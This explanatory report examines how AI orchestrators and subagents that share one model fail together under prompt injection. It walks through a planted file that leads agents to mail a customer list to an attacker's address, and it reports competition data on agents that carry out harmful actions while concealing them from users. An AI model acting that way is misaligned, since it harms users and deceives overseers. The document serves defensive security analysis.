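# Shared weaknesses when an AI orchestrator and its subagents run on the same model

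## Orchestrators, subagents and what a second check should add

A large language model is a program that takes the text so far and produces what comes next. An AI agent is such a model plus software that turns its output into actions, such as opening files, running code, searching the web or sending mail. Many products now use several agents for one job. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, writes instructions for the others and combines their results. The others, its subagents, each do part of the task and report back. Often all the agents are copies of one model, with the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns input into output). Such a system is a same-model chain, and each transfer of a message between agents is a hop.

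An orchestrator can make mistakes or be deceived by an attacker. One precaution, per-hop scepticism, is to have every agent check the messages it receives instead of assuming that the sender is sound. This takes some time and causes some needless refusals, but it should catch errors that the orchestrator missed. However, a subagent running on the orchestrator's model has had the same training and probably has many of the same blind spots, so it may accept the very orders that the orchestrator should not have written.

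### What a subagent sees, and which model it runs on

Multi-agent systems usually have a hub-and-spoke layout. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator that tracks the whole job, assigns parts of it to specialised subagents and merges their results. The subagents generally cannot see the full task. If the orchestrator splits the work badly or picks the wrong specialist, the agents downstream inherit the mistake and are poorly placed to notice it.

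According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, normally starts with a fresh context window (the text that the model works from), without the user's conversation or the files that the orchestrator has already read. The window contains a system prompt with standing instructions for the subagent's role, a task message written by the orchestrator, and in most cases the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's state. A user can insist on a particular subagent by name, but the orchestrator still writes the task message. The subagent sends back a final report without the search results, logs and file contents behind it. Two summaries therefore stand between the user and the evidence: the orchestrator's summary of what the user wants, and the subagent's summary of what it found. By default, subagents can start their own subagents,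 up to three layers deep, and each layer adds two more summaries.

The exception is a fork, a subagent that inherits the entire conversation, along with the same system prompt, tools and model. By default, Claude Code lets the orchestrator start forks on its own. Forks have the most in common with the orchestrator, but they also cost less than fresh subagents when a task needs the same background, because the system can reuse text it has already processed.

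A subagent runs on the orchestrator's model unless somebody chooses another. In Claude Code, a user-defined subagent runs on the model of the conversation that starts it, and a nested subagent runs on its parent's. One exception is a built-in search agent, which runs on an Opus model for some types of account when the main conversation runs on Anthropic's Fable model. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a subagent without its own settings also inherits the parent's model, along with its reasoning effort. Daniel Vaughan's *Sub-Agent Model Routing in Multi-Agent V2* (2026), a practitioner's guide to Codex, discusses orchestrators that kept starting copies of themselves. The tool for starting subagents hid the field for choosing another model, and users had to change a setting to get it back. The copies also inherited the orchestrator's whole conversation history by default.

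Both companies encourage users to mix models, mainly to save time and money. Anthropic suggests using its small model, Haiku, to reduce costs. OpenAI's sample setup for code review uses GPT-5.6 Terra for the reviewer and GPT-5.6 Luna for a documentation checker, both lighter than its main model. These mixes stay within one developer's family of models, and a weaker subagent can introduce its own risks, even when the orchestrator is strong.

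### Attacks, defences and who may give orders

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a file, to get the agent to follow the attacker's instructions. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is often the user. Researchers measure both by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If 30 of 1,000 planted files get an agent to leak data, the rate is 3%. Because any single safeguard can fail, security engineers rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards in a row so that an attack does harm only if it gets past all of them. How much protection each extra layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks.

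*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. When a Claude orchestrator directs Claude subagents, it counts as an operator or user for each of them. An operator is ordinarily a business that builds a product on Claude, and Claude should treat its messages roughly as an employee treats a manager's, trusting them within limits. Whatever the subagents return to the orchestrator counts as "conversational inputs", in the same class as documents and search results, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands.

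An order therefore has authority when an orchestrator gives it to a subagent, but not when a subagent sends it to the orchestrator. Claude Code works similarly. A subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal task direction, while its own report arrives under a header stating that nothing in it carries the user's authority. Software also scans the report and marks passages that imitate system messages or mention permission settings, though Anthropic notes that the scan does not judge whether content is malicious. No agent's message can count as the user's approval of a pending action or change a subagent's permissions.

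Under these rules, a subagent does not have to obey the orchestrator blindly. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be. This adds scepticism each time one agent instructs another, but it depends on the harm being visible in the instruction.

### One planted file

Suppose a user asks an agent system to summarise a folder of contracts and email the summary to a colleague. The orchestrator has one subagent read the folder, a second check the draft summary, and a third send it. The third subagent has access to the mail account and the company's files. An outsider has slipped one file into the folder.

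The attacker's words may travel unchanged. Suppose a file contains an instruction for any AI assistant working in the folder to send the customer list to a certain "archive" address first. The reading subagent quotes the line in its report, perhaps innocently, as part of the file's contents. The orchestrator then reads it, and if the orchestrator pastes it into the next task message, so does the mail agent. All three agents run on the same weights, so if the wording works on that model, the attacker gets several tries with it. However, a sceptical agent has a chance to notice the instruction, because it is in plain view and in a place where instructions don't belong. The headers and scans are meant for this situation.

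If the orchestrator instead falls for the line and acts on it, it writes an order in its own words to attach the customer list and send a copy to the archive address along with the summary. The order contains neither the attacker's phrasing nor any sign of where the idea came from. Information from a file has become an instruction from an agent entitled to give one. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) includes this pattern in a catalogue of threats drawn up with the help of generative AI. One agent builds the details of an action from untrusted data, and the next agent, which lacks the upstream context, assumes that they are valid. Shared weights have little to do with this, since a mail agent from a rival developer would receive the same bland order and might well carry it out. To do better, it would have to find out where the address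 came from, which it can't do from its fresh context.

The file may contain a false claim instead of an instruction, such as that the notice period in the main contract is now 90 days, whatever the signed version says. The reading subagent accepts this, the draft repeats it, and the checking subagent finds the draft clear and plausible. If the checker never opens the contract, it cannot catch the error. If it does open the folder, it reads the same two documents that misled the first reader and tends to weigh them the same way.

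This kind of failure doesn't require an attacker. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. The purchasing agent uses the forecast and places rush orders for enough material for 105,000 units. They argue that a human colleague might have questioned the figure, whereas an AI agent typically accepts flawed input from a peer and builds on it. The purchasing agent received the number without the chart, so even if it had questioned the figure, it would have had little to check it against.

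### Weights, context and evidence

Agents in a chain can share more than a model's weights. They can also share a prompt and context, meaning the instructions and conversation they work from, and they can share evidence, as when all of them depend on one reading of one file. In practice, agents can share one of these without the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

The remedy for shared weights is model diversity, which means using different language models for different agents. It helps most when the later agent reads the same deceptive material as the first, as with the quoted instruction or the false notice period, because a text that fools one model may not fool another. How often a second model avoids the first one's mistake has to be tested. Different product names are a poor guide, since developers train their models on similar data with similar methods.

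Prompt diversity means giving the same model different instructions or roles. The checking subagent might be told to look for instructions hidden in the files, or to assume that one document is forged. This is easy to do, and there is some reason to expect an effect: Reid and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a request can dramatically alter an agent's performance. Rewording a prompt can therefore stop an attack from working, but it can also break a check that used to work. Subagents with different prompts may also still share other parts of their context. Most Claude Code subagents load the project's instruction files at the start, so an attacker who could alter one of those files would reach nearly all of them at once.

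When agents share evidence, the checker needs separate access to the source, so it opens the contract itself instead of relying on the draft. This remedy fits the rewritten order and the misread chart, where another model or another prompt would have worked from the same misleading message. It carries a risk that the other remedies lack, because an agent that opens the folder is also exposed to the planted file. The user's original request is also evidence, and it is usually safer to read. If the mail agent could see that the user had asked for a summary to go to one colleague, the extra attachment and the extra address would stand out without the agent having to read anything the attacker wrote. A fresh subagent in Claude Code does not normally see that request. A fork does, but it also gets the rest of the conversation, including anything that deceived the orchestrator.

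### The worry about copies

Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, call this worry monoculture collapse. They write that agents built on similar models have correlated vulnerabilities to the same inputs or scenarios. It is one of six failure modes they list for multi-agent systems within a single organisation. They distinguish it from cascades like the misread chart and from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors until they reach a false consensus. Keeping agents from influencing each other does not prevent monoculture collapse, because two copies that never exchange a message can still suffer it.

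*Scaling Sameness*, a later explainer from Gradient Institute, compares copies of a model to engineers inspecting a bridge. If three engineers agree that the bridge is sound, their agreement is evidence, but three copies of a model may agree because they are all wrong in the same way. To a person monitoring the outputs, this would look the same as success. The explainer also uses the Swiss cheese model of defence in depth, in which each safeguard has holes that the next one covers. Copies of one model have holes in the same places. Gradient Institute therefore advises overseers to treat unanimous agreement on novel or ambiguous cases as a possible red flag. It recommends varying the models, training approaches, prompts and reasoning methods, and adding human review and rule-based checks, though it acknowledges that diversity may reduce consistency and efficiency.

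The 2025 report is limited evidence because it identifies a way for systems to fail but doesn't establish how often they do. The institute later described the idea as having been "largely a theoretical concern" at the time, grounded in earlier writing about algorithmic monocultures. The explainer cites measurements of correlated mistakes across hundreds of models, but those are mistakes on benchmark questions, and a model's errors under attack may not match them.

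Askell and colleagues at Anthropic raise a similar concern. One reason they give for Claude to be slow to act on its own judgement is that its errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations". They also advise Claude to think of a response as a policy, by imagining a thousand different users who all send the same message. They have the users' differing intentions in mind, but the exercise also applies to planted text. If Claude tends to respond to a line in a certain way in a given context, it will tend to do so wherever that line appears.

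The same authors reassure Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and operators can have independent safeguards in place. This is sensible up to a point, since an agent that treats every borderline order as its personal responsibility will refuse many harmless ones. In a same-model chain, though, the reassurance depends heavily on whether those safeguards are independent. A permission prompt that goes to a human is independent, as is a filter that runs on fixed rules, but it is much less clear that another copy of Claude is.

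### The case for a second copy

Many people who build these systems believe the opposite, that a second copy with a clean context may notice what the first one missed, and they have decent grounds. OpenAI warns of context pollution, in which noisy intermediate output buries the useful information, and of context rot, a gradual loss of performance as a conversation fills with less relevant detail. An orchestrator late in a long job suffers from both. If an attacker has deceived it, its context also contains the attacker's text and whatever justification it produced for going along, and everything it writes next continues from there. A new session starts without any of this. Using one as a checker is called fresh-context review. As an example of nesting, Anthropic describes a similar setup in which a reviewer subagent starts a separate verifier for each of its findings.

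Chance also helps, because the software picks a model's output partly at random. The same model can respond differently to an identical input, and an attack that worked once may fail on the next run. Reid and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that several agents that vote or average their outputs can correct individual errors, much as ensembles of models do elsewhere in machine learning.

The two intuitions are compatible because they concern different errors. Some mistakes arise in a particular run, from a cluttered context, an unlucky sample or a careless paraphrase, and a fresh copy has a good chance of catching those. Others come from the model itself and will turn up in every copy, however clean the context. An attacker with access to the same model can make the second kind more likely by repeatedly testing a planted file in advance with different prompts and keeping only the wording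 that fools nearly every copy.

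## How likely two checks are to fail together

In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s for building safety-critical software, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and a vote settles any disagreement. If each version fails once in a thousand runs and the versions fail independently, two of them should fail together only once in a million runs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review the mathematics that grew out of this idea and explain why we can't assume that the failure rates can be multiplied this way. The same mathematics applies to two AI agents that check the same file or the same order.

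### Two checks of the same kind

Suppose attacks of many kinds arrive at random, and let θ(x) be the chance that a given check fails to stop attack x. For a language model, this chance can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because the output is partly random. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) defined θ(x) for ordinary programs as the share of programmers whose version would fail on input x, and worked out how often several versions fail at once.

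For two checks the derivation is short. On one particular attack, two checks that run separately both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². The defender doesn't know which attack will arrive, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all attacks, written E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

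The term E[θ]², the average failure rate squared, is how often two checks would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much attacks differ in difficulty. It can't be negative, so two checks of the same kind fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if every attack is equally hard to stop. Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low failure rate doesn't indicate independence, which depends only on the variance.

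When one check lets an attack through, that attack is probably hard to catch, so the other check is more likely to fail too. Its chance of failing is then E[θ²]/E[θ]. For two runs of one model on the same input, this is the re-run rate, which researchers can measure directly.

If one attack in ten succeeds against a check half the time and the rest never do, the check fails on 5% of attacks on average. If two such checks failed independently, both would fail on 0.25% of attacks (5% × 5%). But two copies of the same model are weak against the same tenth of attacks, and both fail a quarter of the time on those, so the true joint rate is 2.5%. Adding the second copy therefore halves the number of successful attacks, instead of reducing it by a factor of twenty as it would if the failures were independent.

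If attacks succeed against each copy of a model 5% of the time on average, the rate at which they succeed against both can range from 0.25% to 5%. It is 0.25% if every attack works 5% of the time. It is 5% if one attack in twenty always works and the others never do, in which case the second copy adds nothing. Conventional software is close to the 5% case because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, copying a program copies its design faults. The randomness in a language model's output moves it some way towards the 0.25% case.

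The gap grows with the number of copies. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible spread of difficulty in which versions fail on average twice in 10,000 runs and no input makes more than a tenth of them fail. Under their model, a majority vote needs seventeen versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

The derivation assumes that both checks receive the same x and that their answers differ only by chance. This fits agent chains only loosely, because a subagent often receives the orchestrator's version of x instead. If the orchestrator has rewritten a planted instruction as its own order, the subagent faces a harder case than the original file, and the joint failure rate can exceed E[θ²]. If the attack depends on exact wording that a summary removes, the joint failure rate can fall below E[θ²].

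### Two different kinds of check

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different methods, such as different programming languages or testing routines. Each method has its own difficulty function. On attack x, checks A and B both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over attacks gives

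E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if attacks that defeat A also tend to defeat B. It is negative if B tends to handle those attacks well, in which case both checks fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example, a tenth of attacks beat model A half the time. Suppose a tenth of attacks, not necessarily the same ones, also beat model B half the time. The chance that both models fail on the same attack then depends on how much the two tenths overlap.

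| Share of A's weak spots that B also has | Covariance (percentage points) | Both checks fail |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.25 | 2.5% |
| Half | +1.00 | 1.25% |
| One tenth | 0 | 0.25% |
| None | −0.25 | 0% |

A second model whose failures overlap fully with the first's is no better than a second copy of the first. If the two models failed independently, the overlap would be one tenth, the amount expected by chance.

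The bottom row is hard to achieve in practice. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The one negative value they cite comes from an experiment they call contrived, in which errors were planted deliberately. They do expect different methods to beat two versions from a single method if the methods are equally reliable.

That proviso matters when the second model is cheap. Suppose B fails 90% of the time on a tenth of attacks that A always stops, and 60% of the time on A's weak tenth. A and B then both fail on 10% × 50% × 60% = 3% of attacks, compared with 2.5% for two copies of A, even though their worst weaknesses are in different places. Littlewood and colleagues warn more generally that pairing the best method with a very different one can work less well than using the best method twice.

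For AI agents, "kinds" of check can differ in their model, their prompt or the evidence they read, and the formula is the same whichever of these changes θ. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) suggests that two agents on one model may remain partly correlated even with separate contexts, and treats the size of the remaining correlation as an empirical question.

Evidence from older software is mildly encouraging. Littlewood and colleagues describe fault-tolerant Tandem computers that ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The second copy survived 82% of software failures, because many faults showed up only in a particular internal state and the two machines were rarely in the same one. In another experiment, researchers slightly changed an input that had caused a failure and ran the same program again. Depending on the fault, it failed again between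 0 and 99% of the time. Starting a language model with a fresh context changes its state in a similar way, so it could remove many failures but barely affect others. However, these were ordinary bugs, and nobody had chosen the inputs to make the program fail twice.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the most famous test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of one program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated test cases, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every version.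 Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reworks the data, estimates from the individual failure rates that two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 cases if their failures were independent. The actual number was 1,255, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

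Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can cause errors after rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

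Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students attacked the study. They argued that it had measured classroom programmers following a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the problem was too small to allow diverse solutions. They also said that a later, more disciplined UCLA experiment had found hardly any identical faults.

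Knight and Leveson answered these points in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, less often than the UCLA programs with published failure rates. The students had done their own testing before the acceptance test. The specification was short because it left out algorithms to give programmers as much freedom as possible, while the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed much of the design. Counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested for independence at all.

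The replies are mostly convincing. The best is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. The objection about scale is stronger. Knight and Leveson concede that every university experiment of this sort was limited, and they claimed the result only for the problem they had used.

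They also never claimed that extra versions are useless. When three of their programs voted, the average failure rate dropped from 0.07% to 0.004%. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average gain doesn't guarantee that a particular combination will be reliable.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs to the original specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust. By Shape of Code's count, independence predicts 6 joint failures for the Pascal programs, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424. The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but the Pascal and Rust programs failed together about 70 times as often as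 independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students' programs. These totals combine programs from the same vendor and from different vendors, so they can't show how much of the clustering comes from shared models. Combining several programs still improved reliability on average.

### When one failure is enough

All these calculations assume that harm requires every check to fail, which fits a chain in which any agent can stop the job. In other systems, fooling one agent is enough. With the subagents that summarise and mail a folder of contracts, a bad order has to get past both the orchestrator and the mail agent if only the mail agent can send anything. If the developer gives all the subagents access to mail, the attacker only has to get the order past the one that is easiest to fool.

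The chance that at least one of two checks fails is E[θA] + E[θB] − E[θAθB]. Joint failures now help the defender, because for given individual failure rates they concentrate the failures on fewer attacks. In the worked example, two copies of A give 5% + 5% − 2.5%, or 7.5%, while two models with no weak spots in common give 10%. The difference is much larger with seven agents. Seven copies give just under 10%, since nine attacks in ten never work on any of them, while seven models that are each weak to a different tenth of attacks give 35%. Adding a model with different weak spots, which was ideal in a chain, now exposes the system to more attacks.

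*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) compares rules of both types. OpenClaw is a self-hosted agent system in which a model's output can run commands on the host computer. Under the permissive rule, the system carries out an action if any agent proposes it, and under the majority rule, only if at least half of them do. The table compares the published compromise rates with those calculated for independent agents that each fail 24% of the time.

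| Agents | Any-agent rule, published | Any-agent rule, if independent | Majority rule, published | Majority rule, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 57% | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 41% | 9% |
| 7 | 86% | 85% | 48% | 6% |

Jamshidi and colleagues' any-agent figures look modelled, although they call them observed and report 800 trials per configuration. The figures match the formula for independent agents, 1 − (1 − 0.24)ⁿ, to within one percentage point, which would be surprising for real agents that share models and read the same attack. Jamshidi and colleagues also class their work as simulation-based research, and they write in their limitations section that they analysed only permissive selection, although they report results for the majority rule.

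Those majority results are inconsistent with a 24% failure rate for each agent. At that rate, seven agents produce an average of 1.68 failures per trial. A majority failure requires at least four agents to fail in the same trial, so it can happen in at most 42% of trials, however strongly the agents are correlated. The published figure is 48%. For five agents, the maximum is 40% and the published figure is 41%. Requiring agreement is still safer than letting any agent act, as a matter of arithmetic, but the published figures are poor evidence of how much safer it is.

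Voting can also make failure more likely, which the OpenClaw comparison doesn't reveal. Eckhardt and Lee show that if more than half of a population fails on some input, adding voters makes the result worse. An attack that succeeds against one copy of a model 60% of the time succeeds against a vote of three copies 65% of the time and a vote of seven 71% of the time. Requiring unanimity avoids this but causes more needless refusals, because any single agent can block harmless work. Two models that each wrongly refuse a different 2% of jobs will together wrongly refuse 4%.

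### An attacker who can search

Everything so far averages over attacks that arrive by chance. Eckhardt and Lee state this assumption explicitly, treating inputs as independent draws from a fixed distribution. The assumption is reasonable for radar echoes, but an attacker tries many attacks, discards the failures and reuses what works, so the average over all attacks soon stops describing what the system will face. The risk then depends on the best attack available, the x for which θA(x) × θB(x) is largest.

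In the worked example, any attack on a weak spot that models A and B share gets past each check half the time and past both 25% of the time. The number of shared weak spots affects only how long an attacker must search for one. Someone who tries attacks at random needs about 40 attempts to get past both checks if the models share all their weak spots, and 80 if they share half. If they share one tenth, the average joint failure rate is exactly what independence predicts, yet 400 attempts are still enough on average. A script can easily make that many, and can do so in private if the attacker has access to the same models.

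An attack that gets past both checks 25% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent tries with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The attacker would need two tries on average to get past a single check, and four to get past both. Only a pair of checks that never fail together would stop the attack permanently, so whether their failures overlap matters more than how much.

The 94% assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences, but the defender can change that. If the defender locks the sender out the first time either check catches an attempt, the attacker in this example gets through only 25% of the time. An alarm that a human follows up may therefore help more than another copy of the checker, at least when all the attempts come through one channel. An alarm helps less against an attacker who can plant files in a thousand companies' folders and needs only a few of them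 to work.

Testing can't easily prove that two checks have no failures in common. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 test cases without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand cases. The calculation assumes the cases are drawn at random from normal use, but an attacker searches for the rare cases that fail and can tune the wording against both models at once.

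Separate evidence changes what an attacker has to search for. If the mail agent checks its instructions against the user's original request, no wording in a planted file will add the extra address to that request.

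## Red-teaming competitions: does an attack that worked once work again?

In a red-teaming competition, people attack AI systems in a test environment to win prizes, and the organisers record which attacks work. If the organisers run the successful attacks again, they can estimate how much a second check would add. The re-run rate is the share of these attacks that succeed against the same model again, and the transfer rate is the share that succeed against a different model.

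The most useful figures come from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and at least one succeeded against every model.

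### What participants had to do

Each scenario started partway through an ordinary task that a user had given an agent, such as checking for urgent email or fixing a bug. The agent was about to read a message, code comment or web page, and the participant could write one passage of it. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause, so they had more information than most real attackers. The platform gave the models random code names, so participants didn't know which one they were attacking. This makes the ranking more credible, since Anthropic proposed the competition and its Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to beat.

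In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no hint of it. Software checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. An orchestrator reads a subagent's closing reply as its report, so these successes correspond roughly to compromises that an orchestrator couldn't detect from the report. The success rates understate how often agents carried out the harmful action. When Opus 4.5 did so, its reply passed the grader's check only about 24% of the time, compared with about 53% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

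Of the 13 models, Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Participants successfully attacked Gemini at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, but Opus in only 13 of them.

### Running the attacks again

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on nearly every model, including the one it had originally worked on, and added two models that had not been in the competition. Four models cannot process images, so they were not tested on attacks that depended on screenshots.

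Attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again at least half the time. Some repeats failed even though the weights, the conversation and the planted text were the same, and the main difference was the random sampling of the output. Grading may explain some of these failures, because an attack would usually have been counted as failing if the agent repeated the harmful action but mentioned it in its reply.

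Even so, a 50% success rate on re-runs is far higher than independent failures would produce. If two runs of Opus 4.5 failed independently, an attack that had worked once would work again about 0.5% of the time, the same as any other attempt. The actual rate was at least a hundred times higher.

A 50% success rate on re-runs could mean that every successful attack works half the time, or that half of them work nearly every time and the rest succeeded by luck. Re-running each attack only once can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters to a defender because a second copy of the model adds almost no protection against an attack that nearly always works.

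Between different models, the results depended heavily on which model an attack had beaten first:

- The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81% of the time.
- Attacks that had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, or xAI's Grok 4, worked on Opus only 1 to 5% of the time, but more than 10% of the time on every other model.
- None of the 276 attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On weaker models, 25 to 64% did.

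Across the whole set, 2.5% of attacks (about 67) succeeded against Opus. At least 22 of those must have come from the 44 that had worked against it before, so at most about 45 of the other 2,635 attacks (less than 2%) succeeded.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attacks on robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". This describes Qwen and Opus fairly well but is slightly too simple for the models in between. For example, attacks that had beaten Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, goes further and says that an attacker who cracks the most robust model probably cracks everything. The figures don't quite support this, because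 attacks that had beaten Opus still failed against other models 19 to 56% of the time, depending on the model.

### What this means for a chain of two agents

If an attack has to get past two agents that both read the planted text, the re-run and transfer rates give the chance that an attack that got past the first agent also gets past the second.

| Model the attack has beaten | Model it meets next | Chance that it succeeds again |
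|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | At least 50% |
| Opus 4.5 | Any other model | 44–81% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | At least 50% |
| GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL | Qwen3 VL | Roughly 50% or more |
| Qwen3 VL | Opus 4.5 | 0% |

An attack that beats the first agent may also beat the second. If both agents run on Qwen, replacing the second with Opus reduces this chance from about half or more to almost nothing. If both run on Opus, replacing the second with Qwen leaves it between 44% and 81%, which may be worse than keeping Opus. Both changes result in one Qwen agent and one Opus agent, so model diversity alone can't explain the difference. A different second model helps when it is stronger than the one the attacker has already beaten.

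The sample from Opus has only 44 attacks, too few to tell whether a second Opus is better or worse than a typical alternative. At that size, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. For Qwen, the true rate could be around 1% even with no successes in 276 attempts.

The estimated chance that Qwen and Opus both fail also depends on which reads the text first, though the order shouldn't matter if both read the same text. If Opus reads first, the chance is its failure rate times the chance that Qwen then fails too, which is at least 0.5% × 44%, or 0.22%. If Qwen reads first, it is Qwen's failure rate times the chance that Opus then fails. Qwen's rate was no higher than Gemini's 8.5%, so the result is at most 8.5% × 1.1%, or about 0.09%.

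The likely explanation is that the calculations describe different attacks. Participants adapted their wording to the model they were attacking, so the attacks that beat Qwen were mostly ones that only work on a weak model. The pair's failure rate therefore depends on which model the attacker practises on. An attacker who can only see and test the Qwen agent will usually fail when the text reaches Opus. An attacker who knows that Opus is in the chain can practise on Opus instead, and whatever works there will often beat Qwen as well. Against this better-informed attacker, the pair fails in at least 0.22% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for Opus alone, so Qwen adds some protection but Opus provides most of it.

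### How far the transfer rates can be trusted

Dziemian and colleagues point out that participants could take an idea that worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may inflate the transfer rates. The effect is probably strongest for Opus, because people may have developed attacks on easier models and then improved them until they beat Opus. In that case, many of the attacks in the Opus sample had already worked elsewhere in some form.

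The choice of scenarios could have a similar effect. Participants beat Opus in only about a third of the main scenarios, and these may have been the ones where any model is easier to attack. Part of the 44 to 81% may therefore reflect easy scenarios rather than powerful attacks. A fairer comparison would use attacks on Opus and Qwen from the same scenarios. For a defender, though, the result is much the same either way, because a job that makes one agent easier to attack does the same to any other agent doing that job.

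The transfer rates cover only attacks that had already succeeded at least once, so they are relevant to what happens after the first agent has failed but don't describe attacks in general.

Most models ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, whereas many current agents reason by default. In the paper's only comparison, 35% of the attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K2 succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it, which suggests a modest benefit. Dziemian and colleagues also turned off the separate filters that some developers run alongside their models.

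A more basic limit is that every model read the planted text directly, whereas in an agent chain the orchestrator may first summarise it or turn it into an order. Either step could move a subagent's chance of failing well above or below 50%. The re-run rate applies best to a chain in which the orchestrator pastes the attacker's words into a task message, though even then the subagent's context would differ from the orchestrator's.

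### Templates and family resemblances

Some attacks worked on models from different developers with very little editing. Dziemian and colleagues compared the wording of all the successful attacks and found five groups of near-copies that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. All 63 presented the situation to the agent as a simulation.

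CAISI suggests that such attacks may exploit general weaknesses in how models follow instructions. This is plausible, since developers train models on similar data and for similar purposes, and some use other models' outputs as training data. But one participant wrote all 63 attacks, and the next three groups also came from one person each, so the count of nine models partly reflects how persistently one person reused a good idea. This casts doubt on the exact transfer rates but not on the danger, because a real attacker would also reuse an idea that worked.

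Models also had weaknesses that others did not share. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 broad strategies. One of the most successful worked well against Claude, GPT and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), but other strategies worked much better on some model families than on others. The organisers have also published 95 attacks that beat Qwen3 VL but none of the closed models in the test.

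An earlier Gray Swan competition, the Agent Red Teaming challenge of March and April 2025, had already revealed resemblances among models from the same developer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou, Maxwell Lin and colleagues, reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Some attacks used planted text, and others came directly from the user. The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models.

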